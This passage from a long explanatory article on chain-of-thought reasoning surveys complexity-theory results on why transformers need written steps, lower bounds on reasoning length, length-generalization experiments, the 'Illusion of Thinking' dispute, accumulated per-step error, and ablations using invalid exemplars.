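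- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads at most two inputs.

In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Merging the swaps in pairs takes logarithmic depth, so the cups problem is in NC¹. David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is among the hardest problems in NC¹, because a fixed-depth solution for five cups would give one for every other problem in the class. A fixed-depth solution exists for four cups or fewer.

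A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰ in a single forward pass. Nearly all known results on transformers without written steps place them in this class, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no such transformer can solve the cups problem at every length in one pass.

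Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved the same for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number so that each number could be a single token. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers could answer these problems directly only if its size grew faster than any fixed power of the problem's length.

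A small transformer of fixed size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve equations if it writes out the steps. Five layers are enough for expressions if each line carries out one operation and copies the rest, as when (2 + 4) × (9 − 3) becomes 6 × (9 − 3). Four layers are enough for equations. Feng and colleagues explained that the "effective depth" of the computation grows with the length of the written solution.

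### How computing power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different numbers of steps allow. In the table, n is the length of the input, and the second column leaves out constant factors:

| Number of steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
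| Logarithmic | About 10 | At most, problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Linear | 1,000 | All tasks that track a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups' 120 arrangements |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial (any fixed power of n) | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

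Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A computer can simulate each of the transformer's passes in polynomial time, so a transformer that takes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal added that running so many passes of a large model would probably be impractical.

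The proofs of what a transformer can do assume a somewhat idealized design. A transformer layer uses attention to draw information from other positions in the text. In the idealized design, each position divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring earlier positions and gives none to the rest. The design also changes how the network rescales its internal numbers. The upper limits on what a transformer can do hold without these changes.

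Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result using circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In their construction, each written token records the output of one gate, so a transformer with T steps can imitate any circuit with T gates. Computing a gate deep in the circuit takes no more layers than computing the first one, because its inputs are already in the text. Their theorem allows a different transformer for each input length.

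They also showed why a logarithmic number of steps adds nothing to what a transformer can compute in their setting. Ten yes-or-no steps can produce only 1,024 chains, and a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick the one in which every step follows. With 1,000 steps, there are far too many possible chains to check this way.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, which is the cups problem with larger shuffles in place of swaps. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one object out of five. Models that were trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but did not feed them back as input still did much worse than models that wrote the steps. As in the addition experiment by Nye and colleagues, the extra information in training could not replace the written steps.

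### The informal argument of 2021

The theorems made precise the informal argument of Nye and colleagues about the limits of a single forward pass. In a footnote, they also mentioned a different limit, which is that the total work in a pass grows with the square of the input length, so a transformer cannot perfectly carry out in one pass an algorithm whose running time grows faster than that.

Tracking the cups is hard because the operations seem to have to happen one after another. The footnote's limit does not explain the difficulty, since tracking 1,000 swaps takes on the order of 1,000 operations, far fewer than the million or so that a quadratic limit allows. Feng and colleagues likewise attributed their impossibility results to how little of the work a network can do in parallel, rather than to the amount of work.

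### The unproved conjectures

Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were the same, a fixed-depth method for the cups would exist, and the impossibility results of Feng and colleagues would no longer follow. Some of Merrill and Sabharwal's comparisons rest on similar conjectures about larger classes. The proofs of what transformers can do with written steps do not depend on any such assumption.

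In September 2026, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question of whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ as open. The next month, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to *Open No More* by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026). The theoretical computer science titles in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include one for a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but none about whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

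In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The conjectures behind the transformer theorems therefore appear to have still been open on November 24, 2026.

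Li and colleagues showed that if a transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. AC⁰ circuits have been proven unable to tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of 1s, so this limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture. This is the cups problem with two cups, where 1 means "swap" and 0 means "leave". A transformer of this kind therefore needs written steps even for two cups if the list is long enough.

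### How many steps a problem needs

Showing that 1,000 lines are enough for 1,000 swaps doesn't rule out a much shorter solution. Few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are known, according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026). In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues proved several for a simplified transformer in which each attention head, a unit that looks up information, reads from only one position at a time.

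They found that tasks that track a fixed number of states fall into two groups: those a transformer can answer without writing any steps, and those where the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The five cups are in the second group, so a list twice as long needs about twice as many steps. This result doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

The proof uses the fact that a short chain cannot reflect the whole input. If the number of steps grows more slowly than the list, some entries can be set so that they determine every written token, and therefore the answer, whatever the remaining entries are. But with two cups, changing any one remaining entry from "leave" to "swap" reverses the final order, so the answer is not determined until every entry is set.

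Amiri and colleagues also studied other tasks:

| Task | Steps needed, up to a constant factor | Steps that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Finding whether a route exists among V points with E one-way links | E log V | E log V |

Their multiplication method takes far fewer steps than ordinary long multiplication, which takes about N². The bounds also allow chains to be shorter by a constant factor. When the researchers trained transformers to tell whether a string of up to 500 digits had an odd or even number of 1s, a chain that included only every third running result still worked, but sparser chains did not.

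These bounds apply to the hardest inputs and to one simplified kind of attention. Amiri and colleagues left open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve such tasks in far fewer steps. If it cannot, training models to shorten their reasoning will eventually fail on long problems of this kind.

### What training finds

Most of these theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. For example, transformers have trouble learning to tell whether a long string of binary digits has an odd or even number of 1s, although a solution without steps exists in TC⁰. Amiri and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the answer changing whenever any one digit changes. A network that gives the answer directly must have very finely tuned parameters, whereas each written step depends on only a few tokens. Written steps can therefore make a task easier to learn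 even when a single pass could solve it in principle.

Some theory now covers training as well. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can produce step-by-step reasoning in some cases. Other work proves limits that apply to any transformer, however it was trained.

One version of the cups problem uses only even shuffles, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. Five cups have 60 such shuffles, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ holds, no transformer can do noticeably better than that on long lists of shuffles without using the content of its written steps.

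Small four-layer transformers that had learned to write the running result after each shuffle were always right on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the steps with other text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models that wrote no steps could keep track of about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

The theorems don't explain all of the failures. He and colleagues also tried a task equivalent to tracking even shuffles of four cups and the position of a five-position dial. A fixed-depth solution exists, but without writing steps the models got only 25% right on long lists. They had learned the part that can be solved by counting and guessed the rest. On the five-cup task, models whose chains left out some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing, even though a four-layer model could track about 30 shuffles in one pass. Training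 had probably failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

Large models showed a similar gap. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the five-cup task as a word puzzle about rotating an object. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of the puzzles with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. Without the chain, no model scored above 3%, even on two easier tasks that have fixed-depth solutions. A large network also has enough layers to handle four rotations, so a lack of depth cannot fully explain the gap.

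The theorems explain why written steps become necessary on very long problems, but they only suggest why the steps helped on the grade-school math benchmarks of 2022. GPT-3 has far more layers than a GSM8K problem has steps, yet it failed most problems as short as 6 + (4 × 8). The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and for any single length, a large enough network could in principle store all the answers. In their footnote, Nye and colleagues doubted that the quadratic limit mattered much in practice, because a large transformer might effectively memorize the solutions up to a certain size.

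The theorems also do not require the written words to mean what they appear to mean. A model could represent each of the 120 cup arrangements with an unrelated word and still use those words to find the answer. Filler tokens could not replace these words on a long list, because their content is fixed in advance and cannot record where the cups are.

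## Problems longer than the examples

In principle, a transformer can solve a very long problem by writing out its steps. A trained model may not do so, because the examples in its prompt and training set are usually short. Length generalization means solving problems that need more steps than any of those examples. Models did well in the earliest tests, but the test problems were only one or two steps longer than the examples.

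### One or two steps more

Nye and colleagues trained their addition models on numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on 1,000 nine-digit problems and 1,000 ten-digit problems. The models that had learned to give only the sum failed completely. The models with a scratchpad solved some of the problems, and the larger ones solved more, up to the largest size tested, 1 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test without training. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. The examples in the prompt used two-word names, and the test used names of three and four words. The largest PaLM got 94.8% of the three-word names and 63.0% of the four-word names right with a chain of thought, and almost none with standard prompting. The 62-billion-parameter version, also with a chain of thought, scored 59.6% and 13.4%.

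The drop from 94.8% on three words to 63.0% on four is larger than one extra word would explain. If the model had the same small chance of a mistake with every word, its score on three words would imply about 93% on four. Something else must have gone wrong on the longer names, perhaps in the final step, where the model has to join all the letters.

In the coin-flip task, the examples in the prompt also had two people, and the harder tests had three or four. Standard prompting failed on these tests. A chain of thought helped the larger models, though they were less accurate than on tests with two people. The 20-billion-parameter UL2 stayed close to chance, at 52.2% with three people and 50.4% with four.

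### Parity and variable assignment

In July 2022, a team at Google, several of whom had also written the scratchpad paper, tested much longer problems in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They measured a problem's length by how many times something changes on the way to the answer, and chose two tasks that a simple procedure can solve at any length.

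A person can solve the parity task by reading a string of 0s and 1s from left to right and remembering only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the variable-assignment task, the model reads a short Python program and gives the final value of a variable. For example, x starts as true, y becomes the opposite of x, and then x becomes "x and y", so x ends up false. In the main version, nearly every line depends on earlier ones, so the model can't skip lines.

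Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models of four sizes, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to answer directly. They trained on a limited range of lengths and tested beyond it:

| Task | Range in training | Range in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 10 to 21 digits | 3 to 40 digits |
| Variable assignment | 3 to 8 lines | 3 to 19 lines |
| Parity in strings of 30 digits | 10 to 20 ones | 1 to 30 ones |

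(For the first task, the paper's appendix gives a training range of 3 to 20 digits.)

The models were nearly perfect within the training range, but their accuracy fell quickly beyond it, where the largest model did no better than one with less than a hundredth of its parameters. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on programs whose lines they had shuffled, so it could not have learned to run a program in order. It did about as well as the others on long programs, so they had apparently not learned to do this either.

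### The counting shortcut

In the experiment with 30-digit strings, only the number of ones varied. The fine-tuned models scored 100% on strings with 10 to 20 ones and, on average, no better than chance outside that range.

Anil and colleagues concluded that the models were counting the 1s and matching the total to an answer. A model can learn that 14 is even and 15 is odd without learning that every additional 1 reverses the answer. Learning the answer for 15 then doesn't help it with 25. When a string had far more 1s than 0s, the models tended to give the same answer regardless of the exact number of 1s, so they scored close to 100% on one total and 0% on the next.

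*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that transformers still did well on longer strings than they were trained on when the task depended on counting or on which symbol was in the majority, but not when it depended on parity.

The models also tended to process the programs in parallel. Their accuracy depended less on the number of lines than on the length of the longest chain in which each line depended on the result of the previous one. A model could handle a program with more lines than any in training if its longest chain was no longer than those in training.

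Accuracy within the training range did not predict accuracy on longer problems. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different settings, such as how much each training step changed its parameters. The resulting models did about equally well on problems of familiar length, but their results on longer ones varied widely.

### Training with a scratchpad

Models fine-tuned on scratchpads also failed on longer strings, even though writing the running answer after every digit should prevent the counting shortcut. For the string 1 1 0 1 1, the model writes 1 0 0 1 0, where 1 means "odd so far" and 0 means "even so far". Each step needs only the previous result and the next digit.

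On a string longer than those in training, a model got even the first few steps wrong, although it could do the same steps on a shorter string. A fixed chance of error at each step would not cause this, since the tenth step would then be just as reliable in a string of 40 digits as in one of 15.

Anil and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was how a model represents position. LaMDA adjusts its attention according to the distance between tokens, and a longer string contains distances that the model has not trained on. Another was the end-of-text token, since a model may learn to stop at the usual length.

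To remove both problems, the researchers added meaningless tokens before and after each string and its scratchpad. Every example then had the same total length, and the digit needed next was always the same distance away. This helped, but the models still did much worse on longer strings.

The third possible cause was distraction by irrelevant tokens. Suppose the model has written 1 0 0 in its scratchpad for the string 1 1 0 1 1. To continue, it needs only the last 0 it wrote and the fourth digit of the string. When Anil and colleagues hid all the other digits, the model solved longer strings perfectly. Irrelevant digits in the string did more harm than those in the scratchpad. So the model had learned to do each step, but could not reliably find the digit it needed in a longer string.

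This may also explain why the addition scratchpad worked somewhat better. Each line repeats only the digits still to be added, so the next two to add are always the last digits of the two numbers. But Nye and colleagues tested numbers only up to two digits longer than those in training, and Anil and colleagues called the improvement modest.

### Why exemplars carried further

The best results on long problems came from prompting. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a coin-flip problem and gave the largest LaMDA a few solved examples, most with three or four people. The model then wrote solutions of up to 20 steps, and its accuracy stayed well above chance.

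Their examples tracked the coin's state after each person's turn, with lines such as "After Ward flips, coin becomes heads." Wei and colleagues' examples had counted the flips instead, which is close to the shortcut that failed in the fine-tuned models.

A few examples in a prompt achieved what training on a million could not, probably because fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to a narrow range of lengths. Any shortcut that works within that range is then good enough. A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, and the model has to continue a visible pattern, which it has already learned to do with texts of many lengths. The format probably helped too, since every step had a number and a person's name to mark the model's place, while the strings of 0s and 1s had no such markers.

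Anil and colleagues then combined the two methods by fine-tuning LaMDA with exemplars in the prompt. On the coin problem, this improved accuracy at all lengths. On variable assignment, which the model did poorly before fine-tuning, the exemplars made little difference, and accuracy again fell on longer programs. The same happened when they presented the coin problem in an artificial style that the model could not handle before fine-tuning. They suggested that fine-tuning preserves length generalization only if the model can already do the task reasonably well, but left a thorough test to others.

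### How small errors add up

Even a model that follows the right procedure will sometimes slip. As in the argument about emergent abilities, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

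H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of the table uses s = 50%:

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The models in the last two rows would score almost the same on one-step problems, but the model in the bottom row can handle problems ten times as long. Progress on long problems can therefore be fast even when scores on short ones have almost stopped rising.

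Accumulated error and failure to follow the procedure both lower the final score, but they are different problems. When errors accumulate, the first mistake can come at any step, and early steps are as accurate in a long problem as in a short one. The LaMDA model that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned with coin exemplars came close to this pattern, with a roughly constant error rate from step to step. The models trained on scratchpads without exemplars made mistakes from the beginning of a long string. More accurate arithmetic would not have helped them, because they often used the wrong digit.

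*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also gives theoretical support for written steps, by deriving upper bounds on a trained transformer's error on parity. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the string if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes a chain of thought. Because these are upper bounds, actual models may do better than either.

### Shorter problems and better formats

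One remedy is to turn a long problem into a series of short ones. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced this in 2022 as least-to-most prompting. Examples in the prompt show the model how to break a problem into parts and use the answer to one part in the next. To join the last letters of four words, for example, the model first joins those of two words, then adds the last letter of the third word, and then that of the fourth. Each step looks like one in the examples, however long the list is. On long lists, this method worked much better than an ordinary chain of thought, but it suits only problems that divide neatly into parts.

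Another remedy is a scratchpad in which the model can easily find what it needs. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, modeled theirs on a Turing machine, which changes one symbol at a time. Each line copies the one before with a few small changes. For 4324 + 139, the steps are as follows:

| Text | What happens |
|---|---|
| 432e + 13j (1, 3) | Letters mark the digits to add: e stands for 4 and j for 9. 4 + 9 = 13, so the carry is 1 and the result so far is 3. |
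| 43c + 1d (0, 63) | c is 2 and d is 3. With the carry, they make 6. |
| 4d + b (0, 463) | d is 3 and b is 1, which makes 4. |
| e + ^ (0, 4463) | Only e, or 4, is left. The sum is 4463. |

The letters mark the digits the model needs, so it does not have to search for them. Hou and colleagues also changed how the network handles position. Some of its attention heads can attend only to the few nearest tokens, while the others can attend to any token but receive no information about position.

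"Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs" reports that a 150-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits added 100-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time. The method also reached 97% accuracy when multiplying a 100-digit number by a number of one or three digits. But results varied considerably between training runs, and the experiments only went to about twice the training length. "Universal" in the title refers to the kinds of task the format can express, not to the length of the problems.

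Exemplars have helped less with planning. In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested models on rearranging stacks of blocks. A chain of thought helped mainly when the exemplars closely matched the problem, and the benefit shrank quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the exemplars.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models also fail once a problem is long enough. They tested models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

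On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. The reasoning models did clearly better on harder ones, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

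Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to Claude Opus. He blamed the design of the tests. His strongest point concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted every failure to solve it against the models.

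Lawsen also argued that a complete list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi could exceed a model's output limit. But after correcting an error, he calculated that the moves for 12 or 13 disks would still fit, while most models had collapsed before nine. He then suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and most of their programs were correct. This shows that the models could write the method as code, but not that they could carry it out themselves. The program is also a standard textbook example that probably appeared many times in their training data.

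Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves and has a solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move usually came long before any output limit:

| Disks | Moves needed | Typical result |
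|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always succeeds |
| 8 | 255 | First error around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | First error around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes its first error before move 50 |

Accumulated error explains part of this. If a model has a 50% chance of making a mistake within the first 40 moves, and the risk is the same at every move, it will complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks without a mistake only about 1% of the time. A model could therefore score near zero on eight disks without a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

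But at the same risk of error, the model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. A constant risk also doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. The larger puzzle seems to have caused errors even in the early moves, as in the parity experiments of 2022. Lawsen's reply did not explain the failures on River Crossing with three pairs, which is too short for accumulated error to matter much. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

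### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues proposed that the dispute had mixed up planning (deciding what to do) with execution (doing it). To test execution alone, they gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall anything from training.

Without written reasoning, most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen as the runs went on.

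One cause was the growing length of the text, and another was the model's own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the model made more errors later, and a larger model was no less affected. They called this self-conditioning: after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a more likely continuation of the text. In such cases, pⁿ is too high an estimate.

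Models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If the risk of error is the same at every step, the last two figures correspond to accuracies of about 99.84% and 99.97% per step.

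However, errors may not be spread evenly across steps. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the strategy for long puzzles and found that their mistakes clustered at a few hard steps. Average accuracy can then mislead, since a single hard step may stop the model every time.

A program can also check each step by taking a vote among several answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted a model for one move at a time, discarded answers that looked unreliable, and accepted a move once it led every other by a set number of votes.

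To see why this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The probability that the wrong move wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so a solution of about a million moves would still fail about two times in three. Requiring a lead of four votes cuts the risk to about 1%. These figures assume that the votes are independent and that the model usually gets each step right.

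### Long procedures in 2026

Models can now carry out hundreds of dependent steps without a person dividing up the work, but not reliably. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute the MD5 of a text, a kind of digital fingerprint. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and pass on four large numbers each time, and one wrong digit would ruin the result.

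With the main provider, 34 of 105 sessions produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. The other 71 included some that the researchers had aborted during development. An accuracy of 99% per call would give a success rate of only 14%, so the 62% among completed runs implies an accuracy of about 99.8% per call. The success rate fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning between calls.

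The failures included both kinds of error. Sometimes the model carried a wrong number forward, which made everything after it wrong. In seven of the long runs, it lost its place in the procedure and skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, much as LaMDA had lost its place in a long string of digits. Irrelevant text can still cause this kind of error. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into a long task and found that they harmed a running count far more than the handling of individual items.

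The leading models of late 2026 do well on some long problems and fail on others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on keeping track of variables, with four kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example | Result for leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a value once | x = 4 | Good |
| Replacing a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Good |
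| Changing a value based on itself | x = x + 5 | Much worse as the problem gets longer |
| Exchanging values between variables | Swap x and y | Much worse with length, and close to zero on the hardest problems |

Parity is a problem of the third kind, and the five cups problem is of the fourth. The benchmark includes problems with up to 64,000 changes. Writing out the result of every change in the longest problems would take at least 64,000 tokens, so output limits may contribute to failures on them.

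Practical tasks show a similar decline. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes that unfold in stages. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with a few. The score fell much less when the same model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a model's reliability on long tasks depends partly on the software around it.

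## Which parts of the written steps produce the gain

Unlike a direct answer, a chain of thought contains calculations, puts them into words, gives the model more forward passes and follows a pattern set by the exemplars. To separate these factors, researchers have run ablations, which are experiments that remove or alter one part of a method. They have altered the exemplars, the solutions that a model trained on, or the steps that a model had written. These test different things, because a mistake in an exemplar may not affect a model that still depends on its own steps being right.

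### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues rewrote their exemplars in three ways. One version replaced the reasoning with a single equation. Another replaced it with a row of dots, one for each character in that equation. The third kept the full reasoning but put it after the answer. The largest LaMDA scored as follows on math problems:

| Exemplars | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
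|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Chain of thought | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| Equation only | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |

The equation alone produced most of the gain on SVAMP and ASDiv, whose problems are short, but none of it on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues suggested that GSM8K questions are too complicated for the model to turn into an equation without first working through them in words. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation alone, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total.

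The wrong equation also happens to equal 9, so LaMDA made a second mistake in the calculation. This points to a weakness in the test, because a single equation omits the intermediate results as well as the words, and the model has to evaluate the whole formula at once. Wei and colleagues' terse exemplars, which were mostly short equations with their results, scored about twice as high on GSM8K as the single equation. The GSM8K result therefore shows that writing down a formula is not enough, but it does not show that full sentences are necessary.

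The dots were meant to test whether extra computation alone could explain the gain. They did not help, so the computation added by a few dots was not enough to replace written reasoning. But nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots, and there were few of them because their number matched the length of the equation, which may be only 10 or 20 characters for a grade-school problem. A few sentences of reasoning give the model more forward passes than that, and the model can also store intermediate results in the text.

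Putting the reasoning after the answer in the exemplars tested whether they helped just by containing more information or by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. With the same information in a different order, the benefit disappeared, and accuracy fell to zero on the last-letter task and to about chance on coin flips. The model had to write the steps before the answer, as Nye and colleagues had found with addition, but this test didn't show what the steps had to contain.

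### Exemplars with faulty reasoning

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed one component of the exemplars at a time. In one experiment they replaced numbers, dates and similar items with placeholders. Shawn no longer had 5 toys but α toys, and the reasoning ended with "α + λ = π". In another, they used unusual values, such as 5.5 toys or dates after the year 3000. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored as follows on ordinary questions:

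| Exemplars | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 10.1% | 71.1% | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Chain of thought | 27.4% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 60.6% |
| Placeholders | 25.7% | 92.1% | 37.4% | 61.8% |
| Unusual values | 28.2% | 79.7% | 44.5% | 80.0% |

Replacing the numbers in the exemplars with placeholders barely affected the model's performance on math problems, but deleting them removed the gain. In the sports task, using invented players and activities in the exemplars, such as juggling paper cups as part of basketball, removed most of the gain. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the exemplars mainly show a model what to put in its answer rather than how to solve the task.

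Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, objected that most of these altered exemplars were still correct. The questions had changed along with the reasoning, so "α + λ" was a correct way to add the toys. For a stricter test, they wrote exemplars whose reasoning did not lead to the answer.

In one exemplar, the question is how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. In the invalid version, the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 are left, although the 6 appears in neither the question nor the earlier steps. Other versions put the valid steps in the wrong order or replaced them with steps about something else, such as how much hair Patricia wants to donate.

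Wang and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require two facts, such as who the grandchild of a certain king was. (The Bamboogle scores give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.)

| Exemplars | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Invalid but relevant reasoning | 39.5% | 39.4 |
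| Numbers or names in the wrong order | 35.8% | 37.4 |
| Wording in the wrong order | 25.8% | 32.1 |
| Both in the wrong order | 23.1% | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers or names and irrelevant wording | 11.0% | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues reported that exemplars with invalid reasoning kept 80% to 90% of the performance of chain-of-thought prompting. These exemplars kept a smaller share of the gain over standard prompting, about 73% on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle, so valid reasoning contributed something. But of the 196 GSM8K problems that the model solved with only one of the two kinds of exemplar, it solved 62 with the invalid ones.

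When the model answered correctly after seeing invalid exemplars, its own reasoning was almost always valid. It did copy irrelevance, however. Of 20 solutions written after the irrelevant exemplars, 15 strayed to other subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the irrelevant exemplars also ended in the wrong answer, while the invalid ones ended in the right one.

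Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested exemplars with invalid logic on BIG-Bench Hard. Codex again did nearly as well on average with these as with valid exemplars. The researchers wrote each invalid exemplar once and did not revise any to improve the score. On individual tasks, though, the differences could be large, and either kind of exemplar could score higher. The study covered only one model.

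These exemplars also kept some of the method. The one with the misreading of "not not True" begins with two correct rules, which are to evaluate brackets first and to apply "not", "and" and "or" in that order. Only its later steps are nonsense. The original exemplars also had mistakes. One for multi-step arithmetic changed −41 to −61 partway through and then gave (−61) × (−3) as 123, which is the product of −41 and −3.

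### Why a model can learn from a bad example

A language model continues the pattern of the exemplars in its prompt rather than adopting their reasoning. If the prompt contains eight questions, each followed by a few sentences of calculation and a final answer, the most likely continuation of a ninth question is a few sentences of calculation. The content of those sentences depends mostly on the new question and on the many worked solutions in the training data, most of which follow ordinary logic.

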